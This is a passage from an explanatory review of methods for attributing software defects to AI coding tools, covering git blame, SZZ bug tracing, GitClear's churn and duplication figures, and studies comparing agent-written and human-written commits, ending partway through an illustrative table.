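# Methods for attributing software defects to AI assistance in real codebases

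## What it means to blame AI assistance for a defect

AI coding tools write and edit code at a developer's request. The simplest tools complete the line the developer is typing, while agents edit files, run commands and finish whole tasks with little step-by-step direction. A defect, or bug, is a fault that makes software behave wrongly or insecurely. Attributing defects to AI assistance means working out how many of them exist because somebody used one of these tools.

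Attributing a defect to AI assistance is fairly easy in a laboratory, where researchers can generate the code themselves and know where it came from. It is harder in a real codebase, where people and tools edit the same files for years, and studies of real codebases have reached results that look opposed. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. They found that adoption raised static analysis warnings (possible problems that a program reports by reading code without running it) by 30%. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked at the change that came just before each human bug fix in the same file. AI agents had made that change less often than their share of all changes would predict. Both results can be right because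 the studies measure different things, and much of the dispute is about which thing to measure.

### How a codebase records who wrote what

Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores the history of a codebase as a series of commits. Each commit is a change with an author, a date and a short message. Developers usually propose one or more commits together as a pull request, which colleagues review before somebody merges it into the shared code.

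A bug fix is also an ordinary commit. Often only the commit message shows that it is a fix, so researchers search messages for words such as "fix" and "bug". This works reasonably well. When Khosravani and Mockus checked their keyword search on 288 commits, 91% of the commits it flagged were real fixes, and it found 82% of the real fixes.

Developers trace the origin of a line with the command git blame, which, according to Git's manual, shows the revision and author that last modified each line of a file. Whoever last modified a line may not have written the defect in it. If an agent writes a faulty line and a developer later renames a variable on it, git blame shows the developer. If an agent tidies an old file, git blame can show the agent's commit for faults that people wrote years before. Git has an option to ignore a chosen commit and pass its lines back to an earlier one, but somebody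 has to know which commits to ignore. The output also covers only lines that still exist, so researchers have to search the history by other means for deleted or replaced lines.

The author field can miss AI assistance, because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot commits it under their own name. Provenance, the record of who or what wrote a piece of code, therefore depends on how tools label commits and how teams handle them. Some agents commit from their own account, some add a line to the commit message naming the tool, and some leave no trace. Many teams also "squash" a pull request, which combines its commits into one, and Khosravani and Mockus point out that this can erase the agent's name from the commit record.

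### The life of a defect

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues trace a small bug in librealsense, Intel's software library for depth cameras. While replacing bare numbers in a test script with named constants, GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, used the name DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC without defining it. Python does not look up such a name until it reaches the line that uses it, so the script could load normally and then crash partway through. The bug stayed in the codebase for more than three weeks, until a maintainer defined the constant as 3.

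Attribution is rarely clearer than in this case, where Copilot introduced the defect, a trace of its authorship survived, and a person fixed it. However, the fix is a new line, so git blame shows the maintainer as its author, and nothing in the line links to Copilot's commit.

Somebody might also have caught the missing constant in review, so the reviewer may share responsibility for it. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected commits in which developers blame an AI tool for a problem. One message reads "Fix bugs introduced by Copilot (and my poor review skills)". The developer had thought that Copilot got a type wrong, but it had actually called the wrong function. Either better code or a better review would have prevented the bug, so it has two causes, and there is no way to calculate each one's share. AI tools also review code, so a commit message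 that names a tool may not be blaming it. Tufano and colleagues excluded messages like "fix issues reported by Copilot", where the tool had found the problem. "Fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that Cursor wrote the bugs or that it found them, so they accepted such a message only if the rest of the repository showed that the tool had written the code.

A defect may cause no trouble for a long time after release. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the company's preliminary report to reconstruct a worldwide outage in November 2026, caused by a fault in the servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic. An update introduced the fault in July. It passed load tests because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on machines with more. The fault lay dormant for over three months, until Microsoft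 Teams shifted its traffic onto the same servers, nearly 14% of whose capacity had been taken out of service by an unrelated issue the day before. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. The update was by then too old for the usual quick reversal, so engineers had to write a new one that restored the earlier behaviour.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI had no part in that outage (IANS, *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft*, 2026). The case matters here because a study that tracked each change for three months after it entered the codebase (its follow-up time) would have recorded the July update as sound.

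AI has lately made its most visible difference in the discovery of defects. *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (Reuters, 2026) cites the security firm Qualys as saying that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year before. Tools that search for flaws raise the number of known defects without adding any to the code. Anyone who counts defects by discovery date will see a surge and may well blame AI coding tools for an increase that came from AI tools that search for flaws.

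AI is also used to repair defects. In the same projects, Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix words in 55.4% of commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code and in 41.8% of human commits. An agent's name therefore often appears beside a bug because the agent was assigned to fix it. Repairs can also introduce defects. A spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), for *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched security patches caused an outage at the National Security Agency and others at banks. Staff there were hurrying to close holes that AI had helped to find. If a person wrote such a patch by hand, the new defect is in human code, but AI still contributed to it by helping to find the original hole.

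AI can contribute to a defect without writing or editing any code. In March 2026, Amazon responded to reports that AI-written code had caused outages of its shopping site. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the cause to its own systems, which had let one team's error spread too far. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the phrase was removed before the meeting for which the document was prepared. An AI-assisted change ordinarily means one in which a tool wrote or edited some of the code. The wiki incident does not fit that definition, though it might never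 have happened without the tool.

### Three quantities that go by the same name

"AI is responsible for our bugs" can be a claim about any of three numbers.

One measure is the share of known defects found in changes that an AI tool helped to write.

Another meaning is the relative defect rate, which compares the number of defects per unit of exposure in AI-assisted code with that in other code. The unit may be lines, commits, completed tasks or months in use.

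The last is the causal effect of AI use on all defects, wherever they sit:

effect = (defects with AI) − (defects there would have been without AI)

Nobody can observe the second term. An estimate of it is a counterfactual baseline.

These can be far apart. For example, a hypothetical team made 1,000 commits a quarter before it had AI tools and now makes 1,600, half of them AI-assisted.

| | Commits | Defective | Rate |
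|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter before AI | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Quarter with AI: AI-assisted commits | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Quarter with AI: other commits | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Quarter with AI: all commits | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |

A critic of the tools can report that 40% of the team's defects (32 of 80) are in AI-assisted code, or that total defects have risen 60%. A vendor can report that AI-assisted commits have two thirds the defect rate of other commits. The team's manager can report that the overall defect rate has stayed at 5%. These figures are all correct, but none by itself measures the causal effect of AI assistance on defects.

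The 40% share depends heavily on how much the team uses the tool. If AI assisted 90% of commits and both defect rates stayed the same, the share would rise to about 86%, even though the quality of the tool's code had not changed.

The two-thirds ratio looks more informative, but it depends on which work went to the tool. At least three different histories fit the table:

| What happened | Quarter before AI | Quarter with AI | Effect, against the same 1,600 commits by hand |
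|---|---|---|---|
| The tool got the routine work and did it as well as people had | 500 routine commits at 4%, 500 hard ones at 6% | 800 routine at 4%, 800 hard at 6% | None |
| The tool got the routine work and did it worse | 250 routine commits at 2%, 750 hard ones at 6% | 800 routine at 4%, 800 hard at 6% | 16 more defects |
| The tool wrote better code, but overstretched reviewers missed more in everyone else's | All commits at 5% | AI-assisted at 4%, others at 6% | 8 fewer in AI-assisted commits, 8 more elsewhere |

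Each history has 50 defects in the first quarter, then 32 and 48 in the next. In the middle history, the tool doubles the defect rate of the work it does, but that rate is still lower than the rate for work done by people, because they have the harder tasks.

The choice of exposure also changes the ratio. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. If the invented team's AI-assisted commits all added 52 lines and its other commits all added 28, the AI-assisted code would have a little over a third as many defects per line as the other code, compared with two thirds as many per commit.

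The flat 5% defect rate and the 60% rise in defects compare one quarter with another, so they don't show what would have happened without AI. The team might have hired people and reached 1,600 commits anyway. At the old rate, it would then have had 80 defects without AI, so the tools caused none of the rise. Or it might have stayed at 1,000 commits and 50 defects, in which case AI use added 30 defects, even if the tool writes code as well as people do. Or a new set of tests might have cut the rate to 3%, in which case the steady 5% is worse than the rate the team would have had without AI.

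Better detection could account for the whole rise. If the code had 100 defects in each quarter, and the team found half of them in the first and, with AI searching for them, four fifths in the second, the recorded count would rise from 50 to 80.

Real data have the same ambiguity. He and colleagues found a 30% increase in warnings, but the projects they studied also added three to five times as many lines of code as usual in the first month after adoption. More code gives a checking program more to flag. The extra code cannot fully explain what happened in these projects, though, because code complexity also rose, even after they allowed for the pace of development.

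### Three problems, and the rival ways of attacking them

Any method that estimates the causal effect has to solve three problems. The first is attribution, which means identifying which changes were AI-assisted when many leave no trace of it.

Each defect also has to be counted only once. A single fault can produce several warnings, user complaints and attempted fixes, and copied repositories multiply all of these. Tufano and colleagues started with 914 commits whose messages seemed to blame AI for a bug. They discarded 68 as duplicates and 485 as false matches, could no longer open 131, and kept 230. The definition of a defect is also unsettled. Liu and colleagues found 484,366 issues in AI-authored commits, but 89.3% of them were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may never make it misbehave.

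The third problem is the counterfactual baseline. Liu and colleagues chose not to compare their AI commits with human ones because supposedly human commits may contain unrecorded AI code, and an unreliable baseline could bias the result. That choice is defensible, but it means their totals cannot show whether people would have done better.

Researchers have gone at these problems from six directions:

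- Some measure code churn, the share of new lines that developers change or delete soon afterwards, often within two weeks, and treat quick rewriting as a sign of trouble.
- Others start from a bug fix and search the history for the bug-inducing commit, the one that introduced the defect, usually with a family of algorithms named SZZ, and then ask whether AI wrote it.
- Liu and colleagues run static analysis on the code just before and just after each AI-authored commit and count the warnings that are new.
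- Tufano and colleagues go by what developers themselves blame on AI, in commit messages, in shared conversations with AI tools and in interviews.
- He and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in projects that adopted a tool with the change in projects that did not.
- In a randomized trial, chance decides which developers or tasks get the tool, so that the two groups should differ, on average, in nothing else.

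## Code churn and duplication as warning signs

Researchers can avoid having to label each line as human-written or AI-written by tracking how the whole codebase changes as developers adopt AI tools. If the tools do serious harm, it should be visible in the history of the code as a whole, even where no record of AI authorship survives. Measuring the whole codebase also captures indirect damage, such as faults in human-written code that overstretched reviewers miss. This approach can also give early results, because two weeks are enough to see whether developers are discarding code they have just written, while a bug may go unreported for months.

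Most of the evidence comes from GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code changes. It defined its measures in the report *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, January 2024).

### How GitClear classifies a line

GitClear sorts changed lines into six classes: added, deleted, updated, moved, copied and pasted, and found and replaced. It leaves out trivial changes such as extra spaces.

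Suppose a developer commits a new function that includes a line calculating a delivery charge. GitClear counts the line as added. If she later cuts it and pastes it unchanged into another file or function, it counts as moved. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, often so that several features can share it. If her original commit puts the same line in two functions, the line counts as copied. But if she pastes the second copy in a separate commit the next day, GitClear doesn't count it as copied, because it looks for copies only within a single commit.

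The line counts as churned if she deletes or substantially rewrites it by 15 March, whichever of these classes it belongs to. Harding and Kloster describe churn as "changes that were either incomplete or erroneous" when the author pushed them to the shared repository. Only the erroneous changes are defects, and the measure can't distinguish them from the incomplete ones.

Churn also misses bugs that go unnoticed for more than two weeks, as bugs often do. It would have missed both the undefined constant in librealsense and the dormant fault on Microsoft's servers.

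### What GitClear found

GitClear's 2024 report covered 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023. About two thirds of the data came from private companies that had agreed to share it anonymously, and one third from open-source projects, most of them run by Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Churn rose from 3.3% of changed lines in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023. Copied lines became more common, while moved lines became much less common.

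In the report, Harding and Kloster also forecast that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024, based on a quadratic curve that they asked an OpenAI model to fit to data from only 2022 and 2023. Infinitely many quadratic curves pass through two points, so the data don't determine which one to use. A straight line would give the same forecast by repeating the 2023 rise of about 1.6 percentage points. The model's output included a warning that two data points could lead to large errors.

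GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and the end of 2024. Its abstract mentions increases in short-term churn but gives no figure. The report drew on private repositories and 25 of the largest open-source projects, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. Copied lines outnumbered moved lines in 2024, and blocks of five or more lines that duplicated adjacent code became eight times as frequent during the year. Moved lines fell below 10% of changes, a 44% drop in one year, according to Bowley's summary, *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* (2025).

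LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (October 2025), a set of slides presenting GitClear's data, reports churn of 5.1% in 2025. That is well below the 7.1% forecast for 2024 and also below the rate measured for 2023 in the 2024 report.

| | Churned | Copied | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2024 report** | | | |
| 2020 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 16.9% |
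| 2024 (forecast) | 7.1% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| **October 2025 slides** | | | |
| 2022 | 3.3% | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| 2025 | 5.1% | 16.9% | 6.9% |

The two sources disagree about churn in 2022, presumably because GitClear's sample or method changed between them, so combining their figures into one series would be unwise. In the newer figures, churn rose by about half in three years. The vendor Larridin still repeats the old forecast of 7.1%, but presents it as the level that GitClear's analysis showed for 2025.

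Copying and moving changed far more than churn did. Some of the rise in copying comes from the sharp fall in moved lines, which increases the other classes' shares because all six add up to 100%. Excluding moved lines, copied lines rose from about 12% of the remaining changes in 2022 to 18% in 2025. This increase of about 50% is still large, though smaller than the 76% in the published shares.

These figures don't separate AI users from non-users. GitClear's next report, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (2026), does, with usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Harding, GitClear's chief executive, analysed 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week and non-users 9. The regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much, so their churn relative to output was a little over double that of non-users.

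The heaviest AI users, whom Harding calls power users, churned 173 lines a week but made 61 commits, compared with 22.5 commits for regular users and 4.3 for non-users. That is roughly 2 churned lines per commit for non-users, 4 for regular users and 3 for power users. If AI use drove churn in any simple way, power users should have had the highest ratio. Harding cautions that there were few power users, so this is only tentative evidence.

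GitClear's July 2026 study, with the software company GitKraken, covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplicated blocks rose 81% and moved lines fell 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell 74%. Churn, which the earlier forecast had expected to double, increased "only somewhat", in Harding's words. The data start in 2023, when GitClear had estimated that 30% of developers already used AI assistants, so they don't allow a clean comparison of code before and after AI assistance.

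The same study found 47% more code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause. This measure may matter more for defects than any of the others. A program that suppresses an error can keep running with wrong data instead of crashing, so users report fewer bugs and developers have less reason to rewrite the code. Churn and bug counts would then make the software look better than it is.

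### From churn to defects

Harding and Kloster argued that the risk of mistakes reaching users rises as churn becomes more common. Two years later, Harding listed "How does churn correlate with defect rates?" among the questions GitClear might study next, so the company had published the warning before establishing how churn relates to defects.

Research from before AI assistants partly supports treating churn as a warning sign. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) studied Windows Server 2003. The raw amount of changed code predicted defect density poorly, but measures of change relative to factors such as component size predicted it well. The study counted the total change to a component over a period of development, not whether developers rewrote a line within two weeks. Its result is a good reason to test heavily changed components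 more carefully, but it doesn't show that quick rewriting leads to bugs.

GitClear has also cited DORA, Google's yearly survey of software teams, but accounts of the survey's finding differ. In its notes on how to present the 2025 report, GitClear (2025) says Google reported 8% more defects for every 25% increase in AI adoption. Harding cites the 2024 survey for roughly 15% more defects with the same increase. LeadDev gives the 2024 finding as 7.2% more "instability", which in DORA's usage concerns releases that fail or need rework and is not a count of defects. Whichever version is right, the finding relates AI use to defects or instability, not to churn.

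Gradient Flow's *Does AI Actually Make Developers More Productive?* says that a near-tenfold jump in churn, together with rising defect rates, looks less like productive iteration than like teams merging bad AI code, discovering the problems and removing it. But the tenfold figure is not adjusted for output, and the churned code may never have been merged. Harding suggests that senior developers use heavy churn to polish AI code before review. Faults fixed at that stage never reach users, so a team with high churn could be releasing fewer defects. GitClear could largely settle this by reporting pre-merge and post-merge churn separately.

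Duplication can cause defects in a more obvious way. If a copied block contains a fault, somebody has to find and fix every copy, and copies diverge over time. Harding described to LeadDev the pain of having five implementations of the same thing that are "similar yet different". But a copy of working code may be fine when somebody pastes it, and whether it causes a bug depends on what people change afterwards, perhaps years later.

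### Other reasons for the numbers to move

More frequent commits may explain the rise in churn, but they don't explain the rise in copied lines. Based on the yearly counts in Harding and Kloster, developers averaged about 30 commits of 61 changed lines each in 2020 and 47 commits of 52 lines in 2023. Developers who push smaller pieces of work share earlier drafts, so rewriting that used to happen in private shows up as churn. But smaller commits are less likely to contain both copies of a line, which should have lowered the share of copied lines, and that share rose.

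GitClear's pool of projects also changed, growing from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, so at least 797 of the 2023 repositories were not in the 2020 pool. The number of repositories grew most in 2022, rising 54% while the number of developers rose only 5%. The share of moved lines also fell most steeply that year, from 24.8% to 20.5%.

AI can hardly explain that fall. Harding and Kloster assumed that 5–10% of developers used Copilot in 2022. Even if a tenth of developers had stopped moving code entirely, and otherwise worked as before, the share would only have dropped to about 23%. The arrival of many small projects is a more likely cause. The report gives a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but it rests on only four yearly points, so almost anything that rose sharply in 2023 would correlate about as well. The company also estimated the usage figures from a survey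 and a blog post.

Prototyping could account for part of the gap between AI users and non-users. Harding says that people use AI more when prototyping, and that startups and senior engineers adopt the tools early. He shows how much this sort of selection can matter by reporting that regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, but only 25% more than they had produced a year earlier. The ninefold gap in churn also comes from a raw comparison with non-users, so if selection explains most of the gap in output, it may well explain much of the gap in churn.

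AI also lets developers rewrite code quickly, so they may throw away a first version that worked. And if AI reviewers find bugs sooner, fixes that developers would once have made in the second month now fall within the first two weeks. Churn then rises even though the code contains no more faults than before and users encounter fewer of them.

GitClear concedes much of this. Harding writes that churn has many causes, including indecision about the product, and that AI users refactor more because the tools make big changes easier. He mainly replies that churn has grown faster than output, whatever the cause, and that it takes unusual discipline to turn a rough AI draft into code that others can maintain.

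The point about refactoring is hard to reconcile with GitClear's other claim, that the fall in moved lines shows refactoring in decline. Heavy users may differ from everyone else, or the measure may be becoming outdated. An agent can reorganise a function by rewriting it in a new file with small changes, and GitClear would count the changed lines as deleted and added because it counts a line as moved only if its content is unchanged. That probably explains only part of the fall, because in the LeadDev slides the share of moved lines fell by almost fourteen percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while the combined share of added and deleted lines rose by five.

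GitClear has a commercial interest in this research. In its 2024 report, the company recommends developer analytics tools, "including GitClear", to managers worried by the findings. Harding responds that the company's main incentive is to promote measurement, whatever the results, and his 2026 report does include some favorable to AI, such as regular users writing four times as much test code as non-users. The company also deserves credit for publishing the yearly counts that reveal the weaknesses in its first sample.

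GitClear's figures support the claim that, in the code it analyses, developers now copy more and reorganise less. An industry-wide trend cannot show that AI caused this change or that the change led to more defects. A single team can learn more from the same measures because it can keep the projects and people roughly constant. If churn jumps after the team adopts a tool, it can read the churned lines and count how many were faulty. But the team still doesn't know what would have happened without the tool. Estimating that requires a comparison group like the one He and colleagues used to study Cursor, where they measured duplicated lines among other things.

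## Tracing bug fixes back to AI-written commits

Tracing bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs can separate faulty code from unfinished code, which churn cannot do, because each fix repairs something that a developer considered wrong. If AI-assisted commits introduced bugs more often than other commits, that would be fairly direct evidence against the tools.

Tracing can also catch bugs that surface long after GitClear's two-week window for measuring churn. In *AgentSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced one Linux kernel bug to a commit four years older than its fix. However, tracing misses any defect that nobody has fixed yet, so recent commits tend to look better than they will later.

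### How SZZ works

SZZ takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published the original algorithm in 2005. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. The line of code that decides this has the following invented history:

| Commit | Author | Message | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March) | Ana | Add delivery charges | `if total>50:` |
| 2 (April) | AI agent | Tidy spacing | `if total > 50:` |
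| 3 (June) | Ben | Fix charge on orders of exactly 50 | `if total >= 50:` |

Ana made the mistake. Her line gives free delivery only on orders of more than 50 euros, so a customer who spends exactly 50 has to pay. SZZ traces the bug in four steps:

1. Find the fix. Ben's message contains the word "fix", so a keyword search picks out commit 3.
2. Take the lines that the fix deleted or changed, as they stood just before it. Here there is only one, `if total > 50:`.
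3. Run git blame on that older version to find the commit that last changed the line. This is commit 2, so the basic algorithm reports the agent's commit as bug-inducing.
4. Filter out cosmetic edits. Commit 2 changed only the spacing, so a version of SZZ with this filter continues back to commit 1 and correctly identifies Ana's commit.

A study that skipped the last step would count Ana's bug as an AI bug. Later variants of SZZ also ignore commits that only merge other work. Some keep only one candidate commit, either the most recent or the one that changed the most lines.

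### Where SZZ goes wrong

Suppose the delivery code also crashes when the total is missing, and Ben fixes this by adding a line that checks for it. SZZ has no line to trace because he only added code. Lyu and colleagues found that 263 of 1,500 sampled Linux kernel fixes (17.5%) were of this kind. Basic SZZ would also miss Copilot's bug in librealsense, because the maintainer fixed it by adding the missing definition. If AI tools tend to cause bugs by leaving things out, SZZ will undercount those bugs.

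The cause of a bug can also be in a different file from the fix. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who renames a function and forgets to update code elsewhere that calls it. The fix corrects the call, but the history of the call doesn't lead to the commit that renamed the function. In 209 of the 1,500 Linux fixes, the bug-inducing commit had changed none of the files that the fix changed.

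Refactoring causes the opposite problem, in which SZZ finds a commit but the wrong one. If the agent had rewritten Ana's condition as `if not total <= 50:`, the code would have behaved as before and kept the mistake. The spacing filter would not exclude this edit, so SZZ would report the agent's commit instead of Ana's. One variant, RA-SZZ, tries to detect refactoring, but only in Java.

Many bug-fix commits also contain other changes. If Ben renames a few variables in the same commit, SZZ traces those lines too and may report several commits that had nothing to do with the delivery charge.

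For some bugs, people can reasonably disagree about which commit is to blame. Kondo and colleagues found four such bugs, in which an early commit contained a hidden fault and a later one made the program fail by changing how it used that code. In each case, a test passed just before the later commit and failed just after it. Lyu and colleagues instruct their tool to report only the commit that introduced the faulty logic. If a person wrote the fragile code and an agent later used it in a new way, that rule attributes the bug to the person, while a rule based on when the program first failed would attribute it to the agent.

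### How accurate tracing is

To measure SZZ's accuracy, researchers need fixes whose bug-inducing commit is already known. Linux developers often record that commit in a tag on the fix. Precision is the share of commits reported by SZZ that are bug-inducing, and recall is the share of all bug-inducing commits that SZZ reports. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) found that 96.1% of the Linux kernel fixes it studied had a single bug-inducing commit, but basic SZZ reported an average of 1.76 per fix. Its precision was 0.42, so more than half of the commits it reported had not introduced the bug.

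Newer versions use language models. LLM4SZZ, from 2025, has a model choose the suspicious lines and judge the commits that git blame returns for them. AgentSZZ, which Lyu and colleagues built, gives a model five Git search tools and up to 15 turns to investigate. The model usually starts with git blame, but it can also search the whole codebase for a name or follow the history of one function. To choose between suspect commits, it is instructed to consider whether the bug would exist without each one.

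The four-year-old Linux bug shows why this helps. Git blame led AgentSZZ to a commit that had only reorganised the code. The model detected this, searched other files for the function involved, and used the function's old name to trace the bug to its true cause, a 2017 rewrite in a different file.

Across three collections of fixes, AgentSZZ found 64% of the bug-inducing commits behind fixes that only added code, while LLM4SZZ found 41%. When the cause was in another file, the figures were 37% and 14%, so both tools missed most of these commits. AgentSZZ's confidence ratings are little help in spotting its mistakes. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of its wrong answers and found that it had rated 40 of them as high confidence.

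*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) describes an even simpler approach, Simple-SZZ-Agent, which gives a coding agent the fix and every earlier commit to the files that the fix changed. The agent mostly searches these for short snippets, such as a deleted expression or a function name from the fix's message. On a sample of Linux fixes, it scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.54 for the original 2005 SZZ algorithm. It did about as well on fixes published after the model's training data ended, so it had not just memorised the answers.

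Kondo and colleagues went further and gave Claude Code only the repository and the fix, with no advice on how to search. They compared it with the other tools on 79 Java fixes, using the same underlying model for all the AI-based tools:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.392 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.622 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.685 |
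| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Claude Code | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.771 |

Basic SZZ returned 186 commits for the 79 fixes, and 134 of those commits were wrong. Claude Code rarely used git blame. It typically read through the list of past commits, then looked closely at the promising ones.

The 79 fixes come from the collection used in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021). Developers had named the bug-inducing commit in each fix's message, and Kondo and colleagues removed these mentions before the test. Developers probably name the commit more often when the cause is obvious, so ordinary fixes may be harder to trace. Even in this collection, the 2021 study found some fixes that no SZZ variant it tested could trace.

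The developers' labels contain errors too. Claude Code disagreed with the label at least once on 22 of the 79 fixes. Kondo and colleagues judged that Claude Code was wrong in six of these cases and the label in seven, while the other nine had ambiguous or incomplete labels. After they corrected four labels and dropped twelve fixes, Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.938. That score is probably too high, because they rechecked only the fixes on which Claude Code had disagreed. Any wrong label that it matched stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer.

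Tracing with Claude Code cost about 17 cents per fix, so cost is no longer a strong reason to rely on basic SZZ. However, the available comparisons of AI-written and human commits all use older or cruder methods.

### Agent pull requests compared with human ones

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents (Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) with 2,275 by people. All came from Python projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each period, so that both groups came from the same projects at about the same time.

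They found bug fixes by keyword, traced them to bug-inducing commits with the version of SZZ in PyDriller, a tool for analysing Git histories, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one such commit. The share of pull requests that did was lower for agents than for people in all four quarters. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter (p = 0.021), and its effect size was negligible by the usual convention (Cramér's V of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1).

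A negligible effect size can still matter in practice. If a fifth of all pull requests in that quarter contained a bug-inducing commit, a V of 0.068 would mean that about 17% of the agents' pull requests and 23% of the human ones did. The direction of the difference is also consistent across the four tests, and combining their p-values by Stouffer's method, a standard way of pooling separate tests, gives about 0.004. This overstates the certainty because it treats pull requests from the same project as independent, but chance is probably not the whole explanation.

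Tracing errors could make the difference between AI and human commits look smaller than it is. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 for PyDriller's SZZ on another dataset. Suppose a project has equal numbers of AI and human commits, and the AI commits are half as likely to be bug-inducing, so they make up a third of the bug-inducing commits. At a precision of 0.39, 61% of the commits that SZZ reports did not introduce a bug. If half of those are AI commits, then AI commits make up about 43% of everything reported. They would appear to be 77% as likely as human commits to be bug-inducing, instead of 50%.

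Random errors like these shrink a measured difference between AI-written and human-written commits without reversing it, but errors that depend on who wrote the code could reverse it. This could happen if agents more often caused bugs by omission, which SZZ tends to miss. The accuracy tests don't compare SZZ's performance on the two groups, so the size of this bias is unknown.

The comparison also covers only code that reviewers accepted. In the projects studied, reviewers merged 77% of the agents' closed pull requests and about 85% of the human ones, so the comparison leaves out a larger share of the agents' work. The agents' work also included a lot of documentation, which is less likely to break a program.

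Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that the agents' share of bug-inducing pull requests fell between the second and third quarters. They suggest that reviewers may have learned to handle AI code and that the agents may have improved. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests.

### An analysis of 112,000 commits

Larger changes have more room for bugs, so a comparison can mislead if agents and people make changes of different sizes. *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, a June 2026 blog post by swatiahuja that survives as a repost, therefore adjusts for the number of lines and files changed. It compares agent and human commits within each repository, using 112,382 commits from 28 public repositories.

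Compared with human commits, commits by agents working under a developer's direction had 0.57 times the odds of being bug-inducing (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.76). For agents working nearly alone, the odds ratio was 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95). In a standard model of this kind, that second interval would go with an estimate of about 0.64, so the post may contain an error or use a method that it doesn't explain.

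The post also identifies a bias in how some researchers use SZZ. They assume that bug fixes don't introduce bugs, so they exclude fixes when looking for the commits that did. This favours agents if they fix bugs more often than humans do, and the effect could be large. Excluding every commit in which Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix words would leave only 44.6% of Claude Code's commits and 58.2% of human commits to consider. Even if both groups were equally likely to introduce bugs, Claude Code would appear to do so at 0.77 times the human rate.

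To guard against this, swatiahuja repeated every comparison with a stricter version of SZZ and treated a result as real only if it appeared there too. The repost gives no figures from these repeats, so its odds ratios deserve less weight than their narrow intervals suggest. This applies especially to the 0.75, because the exclusion alone could produce a ratio of about that size.

Adjusting for commit size shows whether AI commits are riskier than human commits of the same size, but a team may care more about how many bugs it gets per finished task. If an agent writes twice as much code as a task needs, the adjusted result does not count the extra bugs expected from the extra code.

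### The file-level ratios

Khosravani and Mockus worked on a much larger scale, with over 60 million bug-fix commits, but used a cruder method than SZZ. They worked with whole files instead of individual lines, and calculated:

ratio = (share of human bug fixes that come just after an AI commit to the same file) ÷ (AI share of all commits in the project)

A ratio below 1 favours the agents. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, an open-source coding tool. Khosravani and Mockus treat this as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

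The ratio depends on the period it covers. The definition uses the overall AI share of commits in the project and gives no time window, so it may include years before anyone there used an agent. In a hypothetical project with 1,000 commits, people wrote all of the first 500, and agents wrote 300 of the last 500. People made 100 bug fixes, spread evenly over their own commits, and AI and human commits are equally likely to come before a fix.

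| | First 500 commits | Last 500 commits | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human commits | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| AI commits | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| AI share of commits | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Human bug fixes | 71 | 29 | 100 |
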